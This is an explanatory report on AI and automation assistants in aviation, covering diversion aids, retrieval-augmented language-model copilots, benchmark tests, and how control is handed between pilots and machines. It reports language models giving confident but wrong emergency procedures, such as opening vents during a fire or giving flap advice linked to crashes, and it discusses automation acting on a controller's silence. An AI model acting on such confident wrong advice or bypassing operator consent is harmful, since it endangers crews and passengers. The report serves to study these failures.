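Other designs combine continuous evaluation with recommendations. DLR's Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant, described by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, monitors the flight and recommends the three most suitable airports. DLR's Hawkeye project is developing an app that compares airports on up to 15 factors and always displays the best three. The combined version in the diversion experiment, by contrast, showed only hints until the emergency. If the top three are on the screen from takeoff, pilots have hours to question them but may never form their own view.

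Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI builds the airline procedure into software. It takes crews through all six steps and analyses operational data as they go, according to the company's brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in EASA's first AI Olympics in September 2026. Ryan quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker," and describes the system as a way to organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty.

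As described, this is close to process-oriented support. Whether it works that way in practice depends on details such as whether pilots enter their own options before the software lists any. If the software fills in every step and the crew only presses "next", the crew is reviewing a finished answer split into six parts. Kairós says it validated the system in its own Airbus A350 simulator, but the brochure reports no results. The place in the final shows that the idea interested EASA, and conference attendees voted on the medals, so neither the place nor the medals are evidence that the system improves decisions.

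### When time is short

The brochure's example is smoke in the cockpit, which is hard to handle with any step-by-step procedure. One pilot in the diversion experiment said that a crew can spend hours on FOR-DEC with fuel for only half an hour, and then has to go with a gut feeling that is often wrong. The case for recommendations is strongest when time is this short, because without one the crew would realistically rush the decision rather than reason forward carefully.

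Field research on decision-making has found that experts in a hurry tend not to compare options, but to take the first one that fits the situation, imagine carrying it out, and look for another only if they find a problem. Pilots in the earlier interviews described doing this in urgent diversions. A recommendation fits this habit well if it puts a good option first. It can also suggest an airport the crew doesn't know. Some pilots in the experiment said that colleagues are unreasonably reluctant to divert to Africa, but software that compares flying times would still include airports there.

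On the Munich flight, the aircraft has to turn toward Vienna by 14:10. If Munich closes at 13:40, the crew has half an hour, which is enough to work through FOR-DEC with the table in front of them. The assistant can withhold its recommendation until they have chosen. If Munich closes at 14:05, they have only five minutes for 15 minutes of work. The assistant should immediately put Vienna at the top, with the fuel on arrival and the reason for excluding Salzburg beside it. It should also list what it hasn't checked, such as how many other aircraft are heading to Vienna, so that the pilot monitoring can ask the controller while the other pilot starts the turn.

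## Language-model assistants in flight

The diversion software that ranked Hanover first could weigh only the criteria its designers had given it. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts questions in ordinary words, including ones its designers didn't plan for. This could help a pilot who faces an unfamiliar failure and needs an answer from a manual of several hundred pages. But a language model on its own has no connection to the aircraft, and its answers can be fluent even when they are wrong. Developers therefore add software that supplies it with flight data and passages from the manuals.

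### From a warning to an answer

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe a Stanford University prototype that advises the pilot of a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, the aircraft is on final approach to Seattle in poor weather when two hydraulic pumps fail. The warning leads to an answer in six steps:

1. The aircraft's central monitoring system triggers a master warning and displays messages about the failed pumps.
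2. A plugin in the simulator detects the warning and sends all the messages, along with the current flight data, to a relay server.
3. The server searches the aircraft's manuals and aviation regulations and selects the 10 most relevant passages.
4. It looks up the runways and weather at nearby airports.
5. It combines all this into one prompt and sends it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with an instruction to be concise.
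6. The answer returns through the server and appears in a window over the simulated cockpit.

In this case, the advice was to land. The flight controls and brakes would work less well than usual, but more systems were likely to fail if the aircraft stayed in the air.

The third step makes this an example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and gives it to the model before the model writes an answer. Beforehand, the developers split the manuals into short, overlapping chunks. A second model, called an embedding model, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the query in the same way, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

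sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's vector and c is the chunk's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) use this measure to make a first selection of 20 chunks in a system for Brazilian Air Force image analysts. A slower model then compares each chunk with the question in detail, and at most five reach the language model.

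Retrieval lets the assistant use documents that were never public, such as an airline's own procedures. It also gives pilots a page to check the answer against, but the answer can still contradict that page.

Three professional pilots flew two scenarios, the hydraulic failure and a suspected fuel leak between Miami and San Francisco. All three singled out the assistant's ability to compare nearby airports and suggest where to divert. Pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, but Schlichting and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily a measure of success. Following an instruction, even a wrong one, is usually quicker than working out what to do. The pilots wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. They also wanted it to receive more information on runway directions and the official notices about hazards and closures. Without those notices, the assistant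 could recommend a closed runway.

### Tests in a Learjet and a simulator

The same laboratory tested an iPad assistant with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* compares it to an advanced "Ctrl + F", the keyboard shortcut for finding a word in a document. A pilot who sees a warning light would normally leaf through checklists and manuals, but the assistant can search them and return guidance within seconds. The team used a full-motion simulator at Stanford to simulate rare failures and chains of failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air.

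Twenty-four pilots from the school also flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two test scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers wanted to measure its effect on the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures. They have not published the results. After the Air Force publicised the work in January 2026, FlightGlobal reported that the analysis was still under way and that a paper would follow. The team already has a newer version that talks to pilots and can process images.

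Neither Beach nor FlightGlobal gives the assistant's error rate or the order in which pilots flew with and without it. The order matters because a pilot who has just diagnosed one unusual failure is better prepared for the next. The 24 pilots were also training to evaluate unfamiliar equipment professionally, so even a good result might not carry over to private pilots.

*A Pilot Study*, a simulator study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, reported poor numerical results for the language model it tested. In the simulator, 23 volunteer pilots flew a heavily loaded single-engine Beechcraft G36 from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. Eleven could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which could retrieve passages from the aircraft's manual and other flying material. The others had LISA, which compares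 the aircraft's current state with reports of past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The correct response was to abandon the takeoff, which 80% of the pilots with LISA did. None of the pilots with the language model did, and all of them crashed. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but pilots had to choose the safer runway, take off with the flaps up and climb over the mountains. All the LISA pilots succeeded, compared with 36% of the others.

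Nine of the 11 pilots with the language model did not use it in the second scenario, apparently because it had helped so little in the first. The other two got wrong advice about the flaps and crashed. Slightly lowered flaps improve takeoff performance in most training aircraft, but not in a G36 under those conditions. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the invented advice contributed to both crashes. That is plausible, but by their figures five of the nine pilots who did not use the model also crashed.

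The comparison also can't show why LISA did so much better, because the two assistants differed in several ways. LISA received live data from the simulator and gave short, unprompted warnings. The language model had instructions describing the aircraft and the planned route, and it answered only when asked. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak has no reason to ask about it. Nobody flew without an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model helped or hindered pilots.

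### Shared context or a fast search

An assistant that shares context should keep a record of the flight, track what the crew has done, raise problems without being asked and accept corrections. The table applies these criteria to the systems that pilots have tested and to one that a company has only announced.

| System | Record of the flight | Crew's actions | Unprompted messages | Corrections | Evidence |
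| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeRAAT | Keeps the conversation; receives flight data when a warning or question triggers it | Visible only through aircraft data, such as autopilot mode | Yes, after a warning or caution | Pilot can type them; effect not tested | Three pilots in a simulator |
| Stanford's iPad assistant | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Pilots can ask follow-up questions | 24 pilots in a Learjet; no published results |
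| LISA | Uses live data; memory not reported | Reminders about flaps, propeller and landing gear | Yes, throughout the flight | No conversation | 23 pilots in a simulator, including the comparison group |
| AIR-DA (JARVIS) | Not reported | Tracks radio calls on the ground | Not reported | Not reported | 21 pilots in a simulator; no published results |
| DARWIN's digital co-pilot | Not reported | Detects drowsiness and incapacitation | Yes | Not reported | Four test flights; no published measurements |
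| Skylar | Continuous monitoring of radio and weather (announced) | Automated checklists (announced) | Suggested radio replies (announced) | Not reported | No published tests |

LeRAAT is mostly a fast search tool with good access to aircraft data. On the Munich flight, it could have compared Vienna and Salzburg as soon as a pilot asked. It would have had no record of the crew's agreement to go to Vienna unless somebody had typed it in. Between warnings, it monitors only for the next warning, so it would not have followed the storms during the flight.

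The US company Skyryse describes an assistant, Skylar, that comes closer to shared context. Skylar is part of its flight control system, SkyOS. Ryan's *Skyryse Launches Skylar AI Flight Assistant* reports that Skylar continuously monitors air traffic control and weather broadcasts, handles checklists and calculates fuel burn. It can also process a controller's instruction, suggest a reply and let the pilot start the corresponding automatic manoeuvre with a single input. These are the company's descriptions, not test results. Skyryse also calls the underlying software "deterministic", meaning the same input always produces the same output. It does not say whether Skylar uses a language model.

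The two SESAR projects have more to report, although the published accounts do not identify either assistant as a language model. JARVIS's AIR-DA, developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, helps pilots with controllers' instructions on the ground, decisions in cruise and preparation for arrival. DLR (2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025, recording their eye movements, decisions, workload and situation awareness. The researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* described the study. According to CORDIS, the project aims to bring AIR-DA to technology readiness level 4, which means that the technology works in a laboratory.

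DARWIN's assistant was tested in flight in May 2025. According to DLR, test pilots acted out drowsiness, and the system responded with several levels of alert and took over some of their tasks. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. When a passenger fell ill, it could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control for the pilot. The flights showed that these functions can run aboard an aircraft, but DLR gives no rate of missed or false detections. DLR also concluded from separate trials that a "teaming display" can support a pilot working alone, but it gives no figures for those trials either.

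Lufthansa and Airbus have disclosed less. At a conference in August 2025, the Lufthansa Group presented an investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, according to EASA (2025). It did the work under a contract that lets companies explore new technology with the agency. Ryan reported that the agency's rules for AI were still in draft a year later. In its account, EASA doesn't say whether the assistant is for pilots or mechanics, or how well it worked. On its website, the Lufthansa Group describes a related idea from a company hackathon, in which a language model would convert official notices about hazards and closures into a form that other software can use. The converted notices could supply the information the LeRAAT pilots missed.

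Airbus (2026) announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May. Some of the joint work has begun, but Airbus doesn't specify which parts. The plans include automating the production of technical documents and "exploring" models aboard aircraft. Airbus's example of an onboard use is object recognition, which is very different from discussing a diversion with pilots. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) does list pilot assistance among the aims. Neither company has given pilots a tool that could be assessed against the four criteria.

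### Plausible but wrong procedures

Newer models still make the same kind of mistake as the 2024 model that gave the flap advice at Telluride, despite having more knowledge. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, so it could read instruments and set switches while an imaginary captain flew. The tasks came from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal without breaking a safety rule.

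OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs and in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs. The failures are less alarming than they might seem from the success rates alone, because two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical outcomes and left something else undone. In only 20 of the 1,604 failed runs did the model complete the task but do something unsafe along the way. Another 276 runs were both unsafe and incomplete.

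The wrong steps often sound sensible. In an electrical fire, the Cessna's handbook says to keep the cabin vents closed until the fire is completely out. Yuan and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models, and all four opened the vents to clear the smoke in at least one run while the fire warning was still on. Nine of the 12 models never completed an electrical-fire task. For an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook says to open the cowl flap, which lets cooling air flow past the engine. Three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of oxygen.

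These models answered from memory because the test gave them no handbook text. The main remedy is to retrieve the right procedure and show it beside the answer, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much that would help. At Telluride, the G36 manual was in the searchable collection, but the model still got the flaps wrong. Two pilots' questions to an old model are weak evidence of how often this happens.

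Running the model more than once could catch some omissions. By the benchmark's count, GPT-5.6-sol left out 25 required steps across its failed runs, and it carried out 22 of them in another attempt at the same task. An assistant could compare several attempts and flag the differences, though this would take longer. It would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and asking a different model may not help either. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time on the 20 tasks from procedures where several models gave the same wrong reasons, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models.

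Designers could also use the model only to identify the right checklist. Conventional software could then display the handbook's exact words, record which steps the crew has completed and block "open vents" while the fire warning is on. That would prevent many of the failures in the benchmark, as long as the model picked the right checklist. None of the studies described here tested this combination.

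### The wrong manual and old data

Retrieval can also find the right procedure for the wrong aircraft. Suppose a database contains manuals for the A320neo and an older A320, and a hydraulic pump fails on the neo. The two procedures have nearly identical wording, so the search might score the older aircraft's passage at 0.91 for similarity and the correct one at 0.90. A different landing distance hardly changes the vector, but it may determine whether a runway is long enough. The remedy is to use the aircraft's registration to exclude every other aircraft's documents before the search starts. LeRAAT's developers can swap in the documents for another type, which works if somebody loads the correct set. Dantas and colleagues store the document title and page number with every chunk, so a reader can at least see where an answer came from.

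None of these studies reports how often the search returns the wrong variant, but there is some evidence that retrieval is a weak point in general. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, asked three fighter pilots to rate a similar assistant's answers to five tactical questions. The three models tested received average ratings between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5, and the relevance of the retrieved text most needed improvement.

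Flight data go out of date much faster than manuals. If a pilot on the Munich flight asks about Vienna at 13:40 and again at 13:52, the conversation may still contain the fuel figure from the first question. LeRAAT reduces the risk of using the old figure by sending fresh data with every question. A timestamp beside each value would help the crew notice an old one. For documents, Dantas and colleagues keep search results for up to an hour but delete them as soon as somebody changes a manual. They don't report how many errors this prevents.

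A model may also treat current data as old. In one of the benchmark's electrical-fire runs, qwen3.7-max dismissed an active fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out. In another, deepseek-v4-pro checked the warning five times and got the same result each time, then opened the vents, restored electrical power and ended the task with the fire still burning. Current data did not prevent either error, which is a further reason to let conventional software enforce the few rules that depend on a warning light.

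Small error rates add up when software interprets data throughout a flight. *Hand by Hand* (2025) tested GPT-4o on readings from a flight simulator and judged 95.6% of its outputs correct in normal flight and 92.8% in abnormal flight. For the 5,773 readings from takeoff and climb, 95.5% of outputs were judged correct, which leaves about 260 wrong. Current models would probably do better, but an assistant that comments on every reading would still need a very low error rate to be tolerable.

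### Speech, delay and lost connections

Pilots want to talk to these assistants, which adds speech recognition as another source of error. If the software transcribes "one five thousand" as "one one thousand", the altitude will be wrong even if every later step works correctly. Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university in the United States, is developing a tool with Eclipse Aerospace that extracts the important information from controllers' radio calls, but its announcement gives no error rate. The usual protection is the readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. This protects against the software's errors only if the pilot reads back what the controller said. If she instead reads a reply that Skylar suggests on the screen, only the controller is checking it. The assistant should therefore display its transcript before any manoeuvre starts,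 and the pilot should compare it with what she heard.

Response time depends heavily on the hardware. The Stanford assistant returns guidance within seconds, while the Brazilian system, running on a laptop, took 7.1 minutes to answer ten multiple-choice questions. That is about 43 seconds per question, which is a long delay on final approach. The system was still much faster than the four analysts, who needed 26.5 minutes with the manual, and it matched their score of eight out of ten.

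Reading the answer takes time too. Many of the pilots at Telluride stopped using the language model after a few exchanges, and its long answers frustrated many of them. LeRAAT addresses this by instructing its model to be concise, although Schlichting and colleagues report no response times. Pilots shouldn't need an answer for the most urgent steps, which the Cessna handbook prints in bold for them to memorise, beginning with the correct airspeed after an engine failure on takeoff.

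An assistant that depends on a distant data centre stops working when the connection fails. LeRAAT used OpenAI's model over the internet, although its design also allows a local model. Both Brazilian systems run entirely offline, so offline operation is feasible, but a laptop can hold only a fairly small model. In the 2026 benchmark, the best downloadable model succeeded in 53.0% of runs, about 20 percentage points below GPT-5.6-sol, and even that model is far larger than the ones on the Brazilian laptop. An aircraft could carry a small model as a backup for when the connection drops. The crew would then need to see which model was in use, because the backup's advice could look just as confident but be wrong more often.

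## Dividing tasks and transferring control

A pilot can ignore an assistant that only gives advice. Once the assistant can load a route, answer the radio or move the controls, its designers have to decide who may start each action, who may stop it and who may overrule the other.

### Three ways to divide the work

With fixed allocation, designers divide the tasks in advance and the division stays the same throughout the flight. With allocation on command, the operator hands a task to the machine and can take it back. With a third kind, the machine can change the division on its own, for example by taking over the radio when the captain is busy.

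| Allocation | Who may start | Who may stop | Who may overrule | On the Munich flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Whichever party the designers gave the task | The same party | The pilot, if the designers provided a switch | The software always calculates fuel, and the crew always picks the airport |
| On the operator's command | The pilot | The pilot, or the software if it reaches a limit | The pilot | "Handle the radio until we land" |
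| Changeable by the machine | Either | Either | Normally the pilot, but the designers have to decide | The assistant takes the radio while the captain works out the fuel |

Fixed allocation is the easiest to learn, but it suits only the conditions its designers expected. Allocation on command adapts better, although it gives the pilot the extra task of delegating when she is already busy. If the machine reassigns tasks, it saves her that work, but she may not realize that she is responsible for the radio again.

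Adaptive automation, in which the machine reassigns tasks, also requires a criterion for when to reassign them. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* links this approach to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In one version, automation steps in when a person becomes overloaded, or ideally just before. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. A low estimate could justify either more automation, because the controller isn't watching closely, or less, so that she has more to do and pays attention again.

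### When to act on a guess

An assistant that starts tasks unasked is guessing what the operator wants. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out how sure it should be before acting. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email's text how likely the reader was to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

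Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, and let u be the value of each outcome. Acting (A) and not acting (¬A) are equally good when

p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

Call the benefit of a wanted action b = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and the cost of an unwanted one c = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). The equation then reduces to p·b = (1 − p)·c, which gives the threshold

p* = c / (b + c)

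The assistant should act if p is above p* and hold back if it is below.

Suppose the assistant on the Munich flight could load the arrival route for Vienna. In invented units, loading it has a value of 4 if the crew wants it and -6 if they don't, because somebody has to notice the change and undo it. Loading the route is therefore justified if the probability that the crew wants it is above 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. The earlier estimate of 0.77 that the crew was preparing to divert is above this threshold.

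A more serious error raises the threshold. If an unwanted route carries a penalty of 16, the threshold is 0.8, and 0.77 is no longer enough. At a penalty of 396, which might represent a small risk of flying toward high ground, the assistant would have to be 99% sure.

The values also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. A captain diverting a flight is both concentrating and in a hurry, so designers can't simply set the software to do more, or less, under pressure.

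The assistant can also ask first. Suppose a question is worth 3 if the crew wants the route, slightly less than loading it straight away, and costs 1 if they don't. The expected values, with waiting set at zero, are then:

| Probability that the crew wants the route | Wait | Ask: 3p − (1 − p) | Act: 4p − 6(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.2 | −4.0 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
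| 0.77 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Asking is best between 0.25 and about 0.83. At 0.77, the assistant should therefore ask, even though acting would be better than waiting.

Asking also limits the damage from a bad estimate. Once the task model included waiting near Munich, the estimate fell from 0.77 to 0.31. At 0.31, loading the route would do much more harm than good on average, but asking would still be slightly better than saying nothing.

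An unwanted question is more disruptive when the pilots are abandoning a landing, so its penalty might be 5 instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is then not the best choice at any probability.

Horvitz also recommends that software do less when its inferences are uncertain. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

The paper doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut. A wrong guess about a meeting wastes a few seconds, but applying the formula in a cockpit means putting numbers on much worse outcomes. Designers who use it at least have to state how bad they think each error is.

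### What each party must observe, predict and direct

Horvitz's rule covers a single decision to act, but most cockpit tasks involve a series of steps in which each party relies on the other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that designers therefore have to divide up the tasks and also support the interdependence between the parties, meaning the relationships they use to manage what each needs from the other.

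Some of these needs are "hard", as when a robot can't do a job without help because it can't lift a heavy object. Others are "soft", as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain, which may help the job go better but isn't essential. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft needs well often separates great teams from good ones.

One method begins with a table of the steps in a task. For each step, designers rate how well the human and the AI could each do it and how much the other could help. They then decide which kinds of help to support and work out what the human and the AI must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other for each kind.

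Suppose a controller gives the Munich crew a new arrival route into Vienna. The assistant drafts the change and the pilots check it.

| | What the pilots need | What the assistant needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | The new route beside the old one, with changed altitudes marked and the controller's words next to them | The radio call, the pilots' entries and whether they have accepted the draft |
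| Predict | That the aircraft will stay on the old route until a pilot confirms, and where it will turn and descend afterwards | When the pilots are likely to be free to check the draft |
| Direct | A way to correct one altitude, reject the draft or take over the task | A way to draw attention to a problem, such as too little distance left to descend |

If the design specified only that the assistant enters routes and pilots check them, pilots could miss a wrongly transcribed altitude in a plausible route. Because the transcript appears beside the draft route, they can spot the error more easily. They can then correct the altitude without deleting the rest of the route, and they don't have to rush because the aircraft won't follow the draft until they confirm it.

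Johnson's team used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator see each step in advance and change, repeat or skip it.

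In the competition, the robot ran 50 scripts over five hose runs, and only half of the scripts finished without the operator stepping in. Eight scripts failed, but the operator recovered from every failure. The operator used a convenient on-screen model for almost all arm commands and the older joint-by-joint controls for only 1%, but three of the five runs would have failed without the older controls.

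The team placed first of 26 teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This shows that the approach can work under pressure, but the teams differed in skill and software, so it is unclear from the score how much the method contributed.

### Consent by silence

ISA, the experimental tower assistant, applies a new runway sequence after a short interval unless the controller objects. For example, if an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, the gap in front of it may become too short for a planned takeoff. ISA then moves the takeoff to after the landing, and the controller can ask why.

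On Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, ISA is one step above a system that needs the human's approval, so a proposal can take effect even if the controller hasn't noticed it. In tests of an early version, some participants missed the arrows marking a changed sequence, according to *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024).

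Other designers have interpreted silence differently. If a LookOut user ignored a question, the program treated this as a refusal and withdrew with an apologetic gesture. Johnson and colleagues describe roboticist Terrence Fong's robot, which asked its operator whether it could drive through an obstacle. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

The less likely the controller is to notice a proposal, the weaker her silence is as evidence of consent. Suppose she would reject 10% of ISA's changes if she saw them, and she notices 80% of all changes in time. Of every 100 changes, she stops eight and 92 take effect, including two (about 2%) that she would have rejected. If heavy traffic means she notices only 30%, she stops three and 97 take effect, including seven (about 7%) that she would have rejected. Her silence is therefore weakest as evidence when she is busiest, which is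 also when ISA saves her the most work.

Consent by silence can still be reasonable. The faster aircraft is coming whether or not the controller responds, so keeping the old order on her screen would leave her with an outdated plan. She still has to clear each aircraft to land or take off, which gives her another chance to catch a mistake. Silence should not be enough to change an aircraft's route, because the aircraft would then start to turn.

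Kirwan and colleagues also found that if the connection between ISA and the controller's screen fails, the display stops updating and the controller can't see a change or object to it. Shift changes are another weak point they found, because a new controller may take over in the middle of a resequencing. They recommend adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist. ISA could also stop its timer while the controller is talking on the radio, and require a positive answer if the change affects the next aircraft to use the runway.

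### Air France 447: an abrupt handover

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board on 1 June 2009. According to the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the agency's explanation that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings no longer agreed.

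The pilot flying said he had the controls and raised the nose, which reached 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other pilot told him several times to descend. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The recordings end less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

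Within about 11 seconds, the pilot monitoring had reported some of the most important information, that they had lost the speed readings and that the aircraft was in "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections against a stall. But the crew got no indication during the handover that they needed to do very little. The aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. Keeping roughly that attitude and thrust would have given them time to sort out the speed readings, and the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

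The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned it. The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the system to accept, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

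Control also passed between the pilots without a proper exchange. The pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority for his sidestick, but the other pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. The A330's two sidesticks aren't mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs.

A shared-context assistant could have given a better handover, such as "Airspeed unreliable. Before disconnection: level, nose 2.5 degrees up." It could also have kept indicating the stall on the display after the warning stopped. Whether this would have saved the aircraft is uncertain. The pilot flying already had a colleague telling him to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat but soon raised it again.

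No cockpit interface would have kept ice out of the probes. Airbus and Air France knew the probes had deficiencies and had begun modifying aircraft only two days before the accident. According to the report, as quoted by AVweb, EASA had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, so a complete lack of training doesn't explain the accident either.

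### The 737 MAX: automation the crews could not identify

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation kept acting instead of stopping as it had on Flight 447. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control wheels, it could start again seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use two other switches to cut off electric power to the stabiliser.

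Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of Indonesian accident investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), MCAS received data from a single faulty sensor, which gave too high a reading for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. MCAS didn't use the working sensor on the other side of the aircraft.

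The crew had a stall warning on the captain's side and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and the nose kept going down. They didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on this aircraft. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem immediately and override the system, according to *Lion Air Flight 610*, an anonymous web page that quotes the report. That assumption overlooks the many other possible causes of the same symptoms.

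Information also got lost between people. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew cut off the stabiliser's power and landed safely. But their defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the problem. The next crew therefore didn't know that the fault had occurred before or that the cutoff switches had stopped it.

In the second accident, in March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. By then, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines how to respond. The crew cut off the electric power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In coactive terms, the crew could probably observe what was happening but could no longer direct it.

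A display could have identified MCAS and shown the pilots that the sensors disagreed and where the cutoff switches were, but it could not have corrected the decision to let one sensor trigger such a powerful action repeatedly, or the certification process that accepted that decision. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) also lists an undetected calibration error in the sensor, along with lapses in training and crew coordination.

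### Pritchett's case for interdependence

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued at a conference in San Diego that aviation too often designs automation to work independently and leaves people to supervise it (Aerospace America, 2026). She pointed out that people are poor at watching for rare failures, which the US National Research Council had already reported in 1951. Most automation can't detect when it is reaching its limits and signal for help, so the supervisor has to keep watching and then take over quickly, perhaps with little recent practice.

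Pritchett also rejects the idea that frequent "pilot error" is a reason for more automation. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, she said, and pilots usually deal with them quietly. Accident statistics leave out the many malfunctions that pilots resolve. Many malfunctions are minor, so the 20% figure doesn't show how many of those flights would have been in danger without pilots, but it does show that dealing with faults is a routine part of the job.

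She wants designers to coordinate the roles of people and machines instead of just dividing up the functions. Her requirements largely match those in the *Ten Challenges* paper, but she adds that the automation should explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can quickly grasp. For example, one pilot might tell another, "I'll slow down if we hit turbulence." On Flight 447, the crew could have had similar notice of what the autopilot would do if the airspeed readings became unreliable.

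Pritchett acknowledges that interdependent systems are harder to design than independent ones. She also suggests giving dull work to automation, such as routine radio calls and broad system checks, so that pilots can do more of the flying. That could reduce boredom, but pilots learn a lot from routine calls, including where other aircraft are and which runway the controller is using. An assistant that took over the radio would have to pass this information on to the pilots.

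### Who is responsible when authority is shared

Pritchett distinguishes authority from responsibility. Under FAA rules, a pilot in command can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but the pilot remains responsible for the flight's outcome. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* likewise says that only humans can be responsible, because even a sophisticated AI is computer code.

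Critics worry that treating software as a teammate will blur this distinction. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) reports the concern that the "teaming" metaphor could lead developers to build systems that people can't control. For example, an assistant might take over the radio while the captain is calculating fuel and accept a descent clearance meant for another aircraft. The captain would be legally responsible, although she neither accepted the clearance nor chose to hand over the radio.

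Xu proposes developing collaborative AI while keeping people in the leading role, with the final decision. This settles whose choice prevails when the captain and the assistant disagree, but it doesn't help much if the captain is unaware of the disagreement. The Lion Air crew could have switched off the stabiliser's motor, but they lacked the information to know that they should.

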